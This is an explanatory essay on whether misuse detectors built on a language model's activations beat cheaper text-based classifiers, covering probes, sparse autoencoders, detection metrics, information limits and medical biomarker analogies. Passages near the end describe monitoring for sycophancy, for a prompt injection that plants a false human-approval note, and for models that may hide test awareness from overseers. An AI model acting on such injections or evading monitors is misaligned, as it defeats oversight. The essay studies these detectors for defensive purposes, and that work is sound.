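# Testing whether misuse detectors built on a model's internals outperform cheaper methods

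## What do these detectors read, and what are they compared with?

A misuse detector is a classifier that scores a request or conversation for attempted harmful use of a language model, such as seeking help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Developers also train their models to refuse such requests, but Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, judge current training methods too fragile to rely on, so a separate detector runs alongside the model. Most detectors read the text of the conversation, but some read the model's internals, which are the numbers the protected model computes while it processes that text. Google has put internals-based detectors into Gemini, and Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a system in which one screens all traffic to Claude. Published studies compare these detectors with methods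 ranging from a list of banned words to a second large language model, and the results depend heavily on which method is chosen for comparison.

### Activations and probes

Before a language model processes a text, software splits it into tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using the lists of the tokens before it, so by the middle layers the numbers for "charge" differ between a sentence about a phone battery and one about explosives. The list that a layer produces for one token is that token's activation vector. Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model used in several published experiments, has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so a request of 500 tokens yields 21,000 vectors. Most researchers use only one layer, usually near the middle. *Detecting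 High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) uses layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B.

A single number in such a vector rarely corresponds to anything a person would recognise. A weighted sum of all of them can, and that is what the simplest raw-activation probe computes:

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The sigmoid function, σ, then maps the total to a score between 0 and 1. A total of 0 becomes 0.5, a total of 3 becomes about 0.95, and a total of −3 becomes about 0.05. To train the probe, researchers collect harmful and harmless examples and use an optimiser to adjust w and b until the harmful ones score near 1 and the harmless ones near 0.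 Training does not change the protected model. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe has 3,585 learned numbers. Its score is not necessarily an accurate probability. McKenzie and colleagues found their probes imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.8 did not reliably correspond to an 80% chance of a positive case.

The formula gives one score per token, and the operator needs one score per request. Pooling is the step that closes this gap, and four methods are common:

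- Last-token pooling keeps only the final token, on the reasoning that the layers have by then gathered up what came before.
- Mean pooling averages over all tokens.
- Maximum pooling keeps the highest value.
- Attention pooling learns a second list of weights, which determines how much each token counts towards the average.

A linear probe gives the same result whether one averages the token vectors before scoring or averages the token scores, provided the sigmoid is applied last. The order does matter when taking the maximum instead of the average. McKenzie and colleagues take the highest token score, whereas *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) takes the highest value of each coordinate separately, which can produce a vector that doesn't match any single token's.

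The choice of pooling rule can decide a comparison. McKenzie and colleagues tried six rules for spotting conversations in which a mistake could do serious harm, a broader target than misuse. Attention pooling did best overall, the mean was close behind, and the last token did consistently badly. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* classified sentences on environmental, social and governance topics, and found that the last token worked best for environmental topics and the maximum for the other two. The differences are much larger on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues hid cyberattack requests in very long prompts full of code. A mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of them, because averaging over so many harmless tokens diluted the signal from the few harmful ones. A linear probe that took the peak of a running average missed under 2%, but it also flagged nearly 14% of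 the harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5% for the mean-pooled probe. A probe that loses to a text classifier may therefore have lost because of its pooling rule, even though the signal was present in the activations.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that converts an activation vector into a form people can often interpret. Its encoder turns the vector of, say, 3,584 numbers into one of about 16,000, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder approximately reconstructs the original vector from the nonzero ones. The entries in the longer vector are known as features. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and limits the number of nonzero features, and as a result many features come to respond to one recognisable thing, though many others have no clear meaning. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, extracted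 a large set of features from a very small language model, and researchers have since trained SAEs on much larger ones. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained a small decision tree to detect requests about bioweapons. The features the tree used responded to mentions of dangerous pathogens, ways of turning a substance into an aerosol, and ways of keeping a pathogen viable.

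An SAE probe is a classifier trained on these features instead of on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a typical method in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* They run labelled prompts through the model, pass the last token's activation vector through the encoder, and rank the features by how far their average values differ between the two classes. They keep the top 16 or 128 and fit the same sigmoid formula to those, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. SAE probes are attractive because a person can look up the features with nonzero weights and form an idea of why a request scored high, which isn't possible with the 3,584 weights of a raw-activation probe.

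### The rival methods

The baseline that needs the fewest resources is a keyword filter, which flags any request containing a word or character pattern from a list. It needs no training data, and anyone can inspect it.

A word-count classifier costs slightly more. It represents a request by how often each word occurs in it, ignoring word order, and learns a weight for each word from labelled examples. Raw counts give too much influence to words such as "the", so most versions first apply TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The textbook page *Tf-idf weighting* (2008) defines the weight of a term t in a document d as a product:

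tf-idf(t, d) = tf(t, d) × idf(t), where idf(t) = log(N / df(t))

The term frequency tf is the number of times t occurs in d, N is the number of documents in the collection, and df is the number of documents that contain t. In a collection of a million requests, using logarithms to base 10, a word that occurs in every request has an idf of log 1, which is zero, so it gets no weight. "Write" has an idf of 0.7 if it occurs in 200,000 requests. "Aerosolise" has an idf of 4 if it occurs in 100, and a request that uses it twice gets a weight of 8 for it. A logistic regression, which uses the sigmoid formula again, then combines the weights into a score. Keyword filters and word-count classifiers together make up the lexical baselines. They are weak in cybersecurity, for example, because a student asking how a famous breach worked uses much the same vocabulary as someone planning a new one.

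Language-model classifiers take word order and context into account, but they need far more computation. Developers can build one by fine-tuning a small model. McKenzie and colleagues replaced the final layer of several open models, which predicts the next word, with a classification layer, then trained the whole network on labelled examples. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained a range of smaller Claude models as classifiers. The largest needed about a quarter as much computation as the model it protected.

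The alternative that takes the most computation is a large model that receives the request along with written instructions to judge it. It needs no training, but a careless prompt makes it a weak baseline. Kramár and colleagues tried eight alternatives to their prompt and saw no significant gain. They took the model's answer as a plain yes or no. McKenzie and colleagues found that some models refused to answer, so they used as a score the ratio of the probabilities the model gave to two preset verdicts, in effect "high-stakes" and "low-stakes". Moving the cut-off on such a score makes the detector stricter or more lenient, which isn't possible with a yes-or-no answer.

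### Why probes are cheap

A text classifier has to process the whole request from scratch. Kramár and colleagues point out that this could double the cost of serving each request if the classifier is a judge about as capable as the protected model. A probe reuses activations that the protected model already computes to reply. It adds only one weighted sum per token, which takes 3,584 multiplications for Gemma-2-9B, compared with roughly nine billion for the model itself. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model classifiers.

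A probe saves computation by reusing activations that the protected model already produces. If it uses another model's activations, the operator has to run that model too. Some designs also add text for the protected model to process. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a probe that appends a question about whether the request is harmful and uses the activations from the end of that question. They estimated that this probe requires 3% as much computation as the protected model, compared with a nominal 0.1% for an ordinary probe.

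An SAE probe also needs the SAE's encoder. Spanioli and David (2026), whose *GATEWATCH* system runs many small detectors at once, count about 59 million multiplications per token for an encoder with 16,000 features on Gemma-2-9B. That is over 16,000 times the work of a linear probe, but under 1% of the model's own. Memory is a bigger problem, because the graphics card also has to hold the users' conversations. The full SAE probe takes up about 113 megabytes, compared with about 0.1 for a logistic regression on raw activations. An operator who has already chosen the features can discard the rest of the encoder, which Spanioli and David estimate shrinks the SAE probe to under 2 megabytes. Compute and memory alone therefore don't rule out SAE features, but the features do have to offer something that raw activations lack.

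### The two parts of the raw-activation probe

An SAE probe and a raw-activation probe start from the same vectors, so the raw-activation probe is the natural baseline when the claim concerns interpretable features. Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with five kinds of classifier on raw activations. When the claim is that internals are worth using at all, the raw-activation probe has to be compared with a method that works from text. McKenzie and colleagues compared such probes with fine-tuned and prompted models.

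A result in one comparison does not imply the same result in the other. If an SAE probe beats a keyword filter, its whole advantage may come from the activations rather than the SAE. An SAE probe that only ties with a raw-activation probe may still be far better than any method that works from text.

### Measuring a detector

Take a service that receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse. A text classifier screens them all, with these results:

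| | Misuse | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 70 | about 1,000 | about 1,070 |
| Not flagged | 30 | about 998,900 | about 998,930 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of misuse that the classifier flags, here 70%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless requests that it flags, here 0.1%. The example is invented, but its FPR is realistic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set their first classifiers to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

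Precision is the share of flagged requests that really are misuse. Here it is 70 out of about 1,070, or 6.5%, so an investigator who opened every flagged request would find about fourteen false alarms for each real case. Such a low figure comes from the rarity of misuse. If π is the share of requests that are misuse, then

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With π at 1 in 10,000, the formula gives a precision of 6.5%. On a test set that is half misuse and half harmless, the same classifier with the same threshold would reach 99.9%. Many published test sets have that even split, so precision measured on them is a very poor guide to precision on live traffic. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors that monitor language models, recalculates precision for a realistic π. In medical testing, where the same problem arises, doctors call the TPR sensitivity, 1 − FPR specificity,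 and precision positive predictive value. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* treats sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, while the predictive value falls as the disease gets rarer.

Accuracy is misleading here because a detector that never flagged anything would score higher than the classifier. It would make only 100 mistakes in a million, while the classifier makes about 1,030.

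The classifier produces a score and raises a flag when that score is above a threshold. Suppose that a lower threshold raised the TPR to 85% and the FPR to 1%. The classifier would catch 15 more cases of misuse but raise about 9,000 more false alarms, and precision would drop to 0.8%. The lower threshold could be a good choice if each flag only triggers a second check, but a bad one if each flag blocks a user. Net benefit expresses this trade-off as a single number. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every possible threshold. A prompted model that answers only yes or no gives a single point on this plot. To compare a probe with it fairly, one sets the probe's threshold so that both have the same FPR, and then compares their TPRs.

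The AUROC is the area under this curve. It equals the chance that a random misuse request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The medical review *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* also describes it as the average TPR over all possible FPRs. This average gives an FPR of 60%, at which no service could operate, the same weight as an FPR of 0.1%. FPRs below 0.1% take up a thousandth of the horizontal axis and can add at most 0.001 to the area, so two detectors with nearly equal AUROCs may differ greatly in the only region an operator would use.

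Overall accuracy can mislead in the same way. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) compared text-based safety classifiers with and without written reasoning before the verdict. Reasoning improved overall accuracy but reduced a fine-tuned classifier's TPR from 40.0% to 13.8% at an FPR of 1%.

Many researchers therefore report the TPR at one fixed low FPR, usually 1%. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues considered a single point too noisy, so they used a log-space AUROC. This is the area under the ROC curve between FPRs of 0.1% and 10%, with the FPR axis on a logarithmic scale so that the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as that from 1% to 10%.

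## Can a model's internals tell a detector anything the text does not?

A researcher who reports that a raw-activation probe beats a text classifier may be making any of three claims. The first is that the probe detects misuse about as well and costs less. The second is that adding the probe to the text classifier improves detection. The third, and most ambitious, is that activations contain information about misuse that nobody could get from the text. All three claims measure the probe against a text-based baseline, but each needs different evidence.

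The claim about cost is the easiest to test. The researcher decides in advance how much lower a TPR an operator would accept for the saving, say two percentage points at an FPR of 0.1%. The researcher then runs both detectors on the same requests and measures their TPR and running costs. The probe's TPR can be lower than the other detector's, as long as the difference is smaller than the agreed margin.

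To show that a probe adds to a text classifier, researchers need to test a model that combines the two, because their separate scores don't show how many of the same requests both catch. Suppose the classifier catches 70 of 100 misuse requests and the probe catches 60 at the same false positive rate. If 25 of the probe's 60 are among the 30 that the classifier missed, the two together could catch 95, even though the probe catches fewer on its own. Flagging every request that either one flags would also combine their false alarms, so a fair comparison requires retuning the combination until its false positive rate matches the classifier's.

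Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this idea into a procedure. They train one probe on the baseline's features alone and another on those features joined to the activations, and subtract:

gain = Perf([B; A]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here B is the baseline's features, A is the activations and Perf is performance on test data. The zeros only keep the two inputs the same length. The more usual comparison, Perf(A) − Perf(B), lowers the activations' score for lacking information that the baseline already supplies. In ELMo, an early language model, that subtraction made the second layer appear to hold clearly less information about parts of speech than the first, at 0.16 bits against 0.20. When Hewitt and colleagues gave both probes the identity of the word, the figures were 0.20 and 0.22.

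The claim that a model's internals contain information the text does not is the hardest to establish, because a detector that uses internals and beats one text classifier might not beat a better one. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, therefore grades such a result as "restricted predictive value", a middle step on a scale that runs from an accessible signal to a valid alarm.

### The information ceiling

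There is also a mathematical objection to exclusive information. Let O be all the text that the protected model has read by the time the detector gives its score, including the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions. Let Y be the correct label, misuse or harmless. The model computes its activations from the text by a fixed rule, which its weights determine, so A = f(O). The conditional mutual information I(Y; A | O) measures how much A reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has O. By definition,

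I(Y; A | O) = H(A | O) − H(A | O, Y)

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Once O is known, there is only one possible A, so the first term is zero. Learning Y as well cannot push the uncertainty below zero, so the second term is also zero, and

I(Y; A | O) = 0

The same argument applies to detectors. Any detector h that scores activations can be rewritten as a text detector, g(O) = h(f(O)), that gives each request the same score as h does. Someone with the text, the weights and enough computing power could compute g by running the model and applying h. The best possible text detector is therefore at least as good as the best possible activation detector. Gao states the result in this form for activation monitors. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues had already proved a version for BERT, another early language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020).

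Activations don't lose any information from the text either, at least when all of them are kept. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that, under certain conditions, different prompts always produce different activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) explains that a full set of last-layer vectors therefore comes from exactly one input, although finding that input efficiently is hard. A probe that averages over tokens cannot have more information than the text and may have less.

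If a chemistry student and a poisoner send exactly the same conversation, the model computes the same activations for both, so no probe can tell them apart. People or models also usually label misuse datasets by reading the conversations, so the text was enough to assign the labels.

The ceiling also applies when an SAE probe is tested against a baseline probe on raw activations. An SAE computes its features from the activations by another fixed rule, so the features cannot contain any information about misuse that the activations lack.

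### Why a limited reader can still gain

Real detectors have limited computing power and limited training data. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, illustrate the difference with intercepted messages in cipher. In the standard theory, an encrypted message is as informative about the enemy's plans as the decrypted one, because a reader with unlimited computing power could break the cipher. To anyone else it is useless. Xu and colleagues therefore define information relative to a family V of predictors that the reader is able to use:

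I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average prediction error (log loss) that any predictor in the set V can reach when it predicts Y from X, and H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest error without X. The difference, H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), measures how much X helps these predictors. Decrypting a message raises this difference, even though it adds no information in the standard sense. If V contains every possible function, the difference equals ordinary mutual information, which processing X cannot increase.

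The requests "Write a filter that blocks malware, not a tool that spreads it" and "Write a tool that spreads malware, not a filter that blocks it" contain the same words the same number of times, so a word-count classifier must give them the same score, whatever weights it has learned. The protected model's layers take word order into account, and if its middle layers represent the difference between the requests, a linear probe can detect it. The probe then benefits from billions of multiplications done by the model, which the word-count classifier does not use.

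Probes should therefore have their largest advantage over lexical baselines, such as word counts, and a smaller one over language-model classifiers, which do similar computation themselves. Even the advantage over lexical baselines should be small if the words alone nearly determine the label. Pimentel and colleagues found this for parts of speech. BERT's activations gave higher estimates of information about the part of speech than a control based on the word alone in only five of eleven languages.

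Researchers disagree about what it means for probing that a sentence already contains all the information in a model's representation of it. Pimentel and colleagues suggested that probing might therefore not be a well-founded way to study representations. Hewitt and colleagues replied that probes should measure how much information a simple predictor can extract, not the total amount. Their view is more useful for misuse detection because every operator has a budget. Under this view, if a probe beats a text classifier, that shows only that the model's computation was useful to that probe. A larger text classifier, or the same one trained on more examples, might do as well.

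### When the rival sees less than the model

The ceiling holds only if the text classifier receives all the text that the model processed. A moderation service might receive just the latest message, or have no access to the system prompt or to the hidden reasoning that many models write before they answer. Suppose that the earlier turns of a conversation make clear that "the device" is a bomb, and the latest message asks only how long the timer should run. The model's activations for that message depend on the earlier turns, so a probe could flag it, while a classifier that receives only that message would have almost no evidence of misuse. If O′ is the part of the text that the classifier receives, I(Y; A | O′) can be well above zero.

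If a probe beats a text classifier that read only part of a conversation, that is a reason to test the classifier on the whole conversation before crediting the activations. Gao asks anyone making a claim about activations to state what information the text baseline lacked. If privacy rules or cost prevent an operator from running the classifier on the whole conversation, the probe's advantage is real for that operator, but it comes from access to the missing text.

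A detector that reads only text may also lack access to the monitored model's weights. This is a minor handicap when the label describes a user's request, but a much bigger one when it describes how the model itself will behave. Judging a request requires general knowledge of what is dangerous, not knowledge of that particular model.

### Asking the model first

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) were concerned that an interpretability tool may look useful only because nobody thought to ask the model to explain itself. They trained 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, each to follow its own hidden rule. For example, a copy might recommend buying a car based on its price and horsepower and ignore the other eight fields in the description. A predictor without access to the weights saw ten of a copy's decisions and had to guess others. The predictor could also receive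 either the copy's own explanation or the output of an interpretability tool.

They derived a limit on what the tool can add once somebody has asked. Write D for the ten decisions, E for the explanation, T for the tool's output, X for a new input and Y for the model's decision on it. If Acc is the best accuracy that any predictor could reach with the items listed, then

0 ≤ Acc(D, E, T) − Acc(D, E) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; T | D, E, X))

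The gain in accuracy cannot be negative, because a predictor can ignore the tool. The gain also has an upper limit, because a tool can raise accuracy only by shifting the probability that the predictor gives to each answer. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, caps the average shift at the square root of half the information the tool supplies, measured in nats (a fair coin toss supplies 0.69). A tool that supplies 0.02 nats can therefore add at most 10 percentage points of accuracy, and one that supplies 0.0002 nats can add at most one. The tool adds nothing if the explanation already reveals the rule.

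When Zhong and colleagues trained the models to explain their rules truthfully, predictors reached 81.8% accuracy with the explanation, 79.4% with the best tool, and 73.0% with neither. When the models gave false explanations, predictors reached 75.0% from the ten decisions alone. Relying on the explanations lowered that to 73.1%, while the best tool raised it to 78.7%. That tool traced how strongly each field influenced the model's answer. Tools built on SAE features stayed within about one percentage point of the accuracy reached without a tool.

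These models followed planted rules about cars, films and policy violations, and none of the experiments involved detecting misuse, but the same design applies to misuse detectors. Before concluding that a probe detects information missing from the text, a researcher should ask the protected model directly whether the request is harmful and include its answer in the baseline.

### Text-only predictors that keep up

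Three other recent studies tested, under favorable conditions, whether activations reveal something about a model that its text does not, and mostly found no advantage. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested methods that use a second language model to describe a model's activations in words. The test questions covered facts about whatever the first model had just read, such as a country's currency. On Llama 3.1 8B, the better of two such methods answered 64% correctly, the same as a model given the original text and no activations. On Ministral 8B, the text-only model scored higher, 68% to 61%.

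Li and colleagues then trained a model to reconstruct the input from the activations, and gave the reconstruction to an ordinary language model to answer the questions. On several of the six question types, including currencies, this did as well as the better method for describing activations. The model that describes activations may therefore have been recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge, which the earlier evaluations could not rule out.

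*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder test, about why a model had behaved as it did. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two of the program's parameters, the model made the mistake only once in 30. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated whether such an edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations, including one that listed active SAE features. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight automated search for better prompts and settings.

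The tools changed the predictor's answers, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Their output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour but hardly ever linked them. One tool's output stated a causal connection for only 0.6% of the edits that changed behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues also trained two models to predict the effects of edits on themselves and on each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

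Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) did find a small advantage in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either that model's activations or those of a different model that had read the same question. On full test sets, the other model's activations worked about as well for all three models in mathematics, and for two of the three on factual questions. But the models tended to succeed or fail on the same questions (about 80% of the factual ones), so a probe could do well by learning which questions were hard for all the models. On questions where the models disagreed, a model's own activations gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none in mathematics. The factual advantage grew through the layers, as one would expect if it reflected whether the model had recalled the fact.

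For misuse detection, the equivalent experiment would compare a probe on the protected model with a probe on another model that reads the same conversation. Whether a request is harmful doesn't depend on what a particular model can remember, so the effect Ashuach and colleagues found gives little reason to expect the probe on the protected model to do better.

### Replaying the conversation

A model's computation while it produces an answer might contain a signal that is lost when someone replays the transcript. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*, using sycophancy, in which a model gives way to the user's opinion, and prompt injection, in which it follows an instruction planted in the material it reads. Neither is misuse by users. They also compared activations with other activations, so the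 study doesn't show how a separate text classifier would have done.

In the sycophancy task, the model read an anecdote from an online forum and judged whether its author was in the wrong. The user added a hint favouring one answer. Oldfield and colleagues also ran each question without the hint, and labelled a case positive if the hint had changed the answer. They kept only cases where the model gave the hinted answer, so a detector could not infer the label from whether the answer matched the hint.

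The monitor was a set of small trainable additions to the model's own weights, switched on only after the conversation had ended. It answered yes or no to whether the hint had mattered, and unlike a linear probe on one layer, it could use the stored computations from every layer. As a check, the researchers added a random vector to the activations, sometimes with its sign reversed. The monitor learned to identify the sign, which could not be inferred from the text.

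They then trained separate monitors on the original conversation and on three kinds of replay. The paraphrased replay reworded the anecdote. The serialized one kept every word but packed the whole exchange into a single user message. The system-prompted one kept the words and the turns and added a notice that this was a replay. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run. There were two simpler baselines: asking the model without any training, and the answer margin, which is the difference between the log-probabilities that the model gave to the two answers in the original run. A narrow margin suggests that the hint may have tipped the balance. The AUROCs for sycophancy, averaged over five training runs, were as follows:

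| Method | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Answer margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Paraphrased replay | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Serialized replay | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| System-prompted replay | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The original run outperformed the best replay for every model, but by at most 0.014, for Qwen3-32B. For Gemma-4-12B the lead was 0.004, with a confidence interval that included zero. Paraphrasing lowered performance by much more, between 0.07 and 0.10, so the exact wording mattered more than the original computation. The answer margin is a single number and needs no training, yet it came within 0.05 of the full monitor for all four models.

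The prompt-injection task used two of the models, because the larger ones accepted or rejected nearly every request. Each model reviewed a proposed code change, with a planted note saying that a human had already approved it. For Qwen3-14B, the original run scored 0.94 and the system-prompted replay 0.93, but the answer margin scored only 0.56. For Gemma-4-12B, the answer margin scored highest at 0.82, but its lead over the original run, which scored 0.80, could be due to chance.

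In 13 to 17% of the sycophancy test cases, rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. Every method did worse on these cases, and the answer margin's AUROC was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The monitors trained on the original run still had the highest average for all four models, often by a wider gap than on the full test set. An overall AUROC can therefore understate how much the original run helps in cases where rewording changes the model's behaviour.

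Even this benefit required no information beyond the full text and the model's weights. Oldfield and colleagues had not saved the activations from the original run, so they regenerated them by feeding exactly the same tokens through the model again. Monitors trained on live activations performed almost identically to those trained on the regenerated ones. The three replays fell short because each changed the wording, the format or the surrounding instructions.

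### Where the text cannot be trusted

The case for using internals is stronger when the text comes from a model that may be misleading its overseers. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, without saying so in its answer or written reasoning. Oldfield and colleagues add that future models may reason less legibly, or without writing anything down. A text reader could still match a probe in principle, but it would have to reproduce the model's computation, which the probe reads directly. Karvonen and colleagues note that tools that read activations helped in earlier experiments, where researchers had trained models to hide a secret and the secret showed up in the activations but not in the prompt. They regard their own negative result as a bad sign for the harder cases, in which nobody can check the tool's answer.

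The argument is weaker for misuse, because the user is the one with something to hide. The model has to understand a request to help with it. If an attacker writes in a cipher that the protected model can read and a small text classifier cannot, the decoded meaning may well be present in the activations, where a probe could find it. That would give the probe an advantage over the small classifier. A text classifier as capable as the protected model could also decode the message, but it would cost far more to run.

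Probes have two further advantages over prompted models that don't depend on hidden information, and fine-tuned text classifiers share both. The first is that they learn from labelled examples. A model may be able to recognise what an operator counts as misuse even though no written instruction gets it to apply the definition consistently, and examples can then convey the boundary better than a prompt. The second is that they produce a graded score, whereas prompted models are often poor at expressing how confident they are. If a probe beats only a prompted model, its lead may therefore come from the training data. Training a text classifier on the same examples would test this.

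## How does medicine test whether a new biomarker improves prediction?

A biomarker is a measurable sign of health or disease, such as the concentration of a protein in the blood. Doctors can already predict many illnesses fairly well from age, blood pressure and routine tests, so researchers proposing a new biomarker have to show that it improves on those predictions. Tripathy and Patel (2026), in *Blood-based biomarkers and major adverse cardiac events after percutaneous coronary intervention*, distinguish three claims that researchers often confuse in papers on heart disease: that a biomarker is associated with an outcome, that it improves prediction beyond established risk factors, and that measuring it leads to better treatment. They reviewed 42 studies, mostly of patients who had undergone a procedure to widen narrowed arteries, and found that high levels of several markers were associated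 with a higher risk of later heart problems. They did not test whether any of these markers improved on established risk models.

In misuse detection, the equivalent claim is that a new signal improves prediction when added to an established detector. The established detector is a text-based classifier when the new signal is a raw-activation probe, and a raw-activation probe when the new signal is an SAE probe. The statistics are the same in both comparisons. Most of the misuse examples here add a raw-activation probe to a text classifier.

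### Association is not enough

Researchers often express an association as an odds ratio. For a test that comes out either positive or negative, this is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds among people without it:

OR = [TPR / (1 − TPR)] ÷ [FPR / (1 − FPR)]

Pepe and colleagues (2004) used this relationship to show that a high odds ratio does not guarantee accurate classification. If a test detects 80% of cases at an FPR of 10%, the odds of a positive result are 0.8/0.2 = 4 among the cases and 0.1/0.9 = 0.111 among everyone else, so the odds ratio is 36. Few biomarkers come close to that. An odds ratio of 3 would count as a strong association in most of epidemiology, but at the same FPR it gives odds of only 0.333 among the cases, which is a TPR of 25%. *Interpretation of Genetic Association Studies* instead calculates the FPR at a fixed TPR. A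 genetic variant with an odds ratio of 1.5 that detected 80% of cases would mislabel about 73% of healthy people, and one with an odds ratio of 50 would still mislabel 7%.

Misuse detectors have to work at much lower FPRs, so they need even higher odds ratios. A text classifier with a TPR of 70% at an FPR of 0.1% has an odds ratio of about 2,300. A yes-or-no signal with an odds ratio of 36 would catch only 3.5% of misuse at that FPR. An SAE feature can therefore be strongly associated with harmful requests, and help people understand the model, yet be nearly useless as a misuse detector.

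A marker can separate the sick from the healthy and still add nothing to the tests doctors already use. A standard blood test for suspected clots in the veins measures D-dimer, a fragment that clots release as they break down. In one of the two patient groups in *Markers of neutrophil activation and neutrophil extracellular traps*, D-dimer had an AUROC of 0.90, and two newer markers had AUROCs of 0.60 and 0.65. Both newer markers did better than guessing, but adding either or both to D-dimer left the AUROC at 0.90.

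Ling, Pai and colleagues (2014), in *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, found in simulations that a new test can add information even when it is worse than the existing test in every respect. Suppose that 30% of patients have a disease and that the existing test has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. A patient who tests positive then has a 75% chance of being ill. A new test with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 20% is worse on both measures, but a positive result on it would raise this patient's chance to 90%, and a negative result would lower it to 60%. This calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently. Ling and colleagues found that the gain shrinks when the errors are correlated. A probe and a text classifier trained on the same examples may well share many errors.

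### The likelihood-ratio test

The standard way to test an addition is to fit two regression models to the same patients, one with the new marker and one without. With B for the baseline's score, N for the new marker and p for the predicted probability of disease, the models are:

baseline model: log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁B

joint model: log(p / (1 − p)) = α + β₁B + β₂N

This is the sigmoid formula again, written the other way round. Statisticians call the models nested, because the joint model turns into the baseline model when β₂ is zero. The log-likelihood measures how probable each model made the outcomes that actually occurred:

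ℓ = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

Here y is 1 for a patient with the disease and 0 for a patient without it. The test statistic is twice the difference between the models:

LR = 2(ℓ_joint − ℓ_base)

LR cannot be negative, because the fitting procedure can always set β₂ to zero. If N adds no information to the baseline, LR exceeds 3.84 in only about 5% of studies, so a value above 3.84 is evidence that N does add information.

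*Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* (Cook, 2018) recommends this test as the first step, since a marker that can't improve the likelihood is unlikely to affect patients' care. *One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* argues that researchers should not follow this test with a significance test on the AUROC. Both test the same hypothesis, that the marker adds no predictive information, so requiring both to be significant only makes a real improvement harder to detect.

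Dividing LR by twice the number of cases gives the average fall in log loss per case. Xu and colleagues base their measure of usable information on this quantity, and Hewitt and colleagues measured the same kind of gain on test data in their conditional probing. A weakness of the test is that LR grows with the number of cases even if the gain per case stays the same. If a probe lowers a text classifier's log loss by 0.0001 per request, LR is about 2 on 10,000 requests, which is not significant, and about 200 on a million, which is highly significant. An operator with heavy traffic could therefore get a tiny P value for a probe that changes hardly any decisions. Cook warns that in medicine, too, an improvement in fit may be too small, or limited to too few patients, to matter.

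### The change in AUROC

The change in AUROC measures the size of an improvement instead of the strength of the evidence for it:

ΔAUROC = AUROC_joint − AUROC_base

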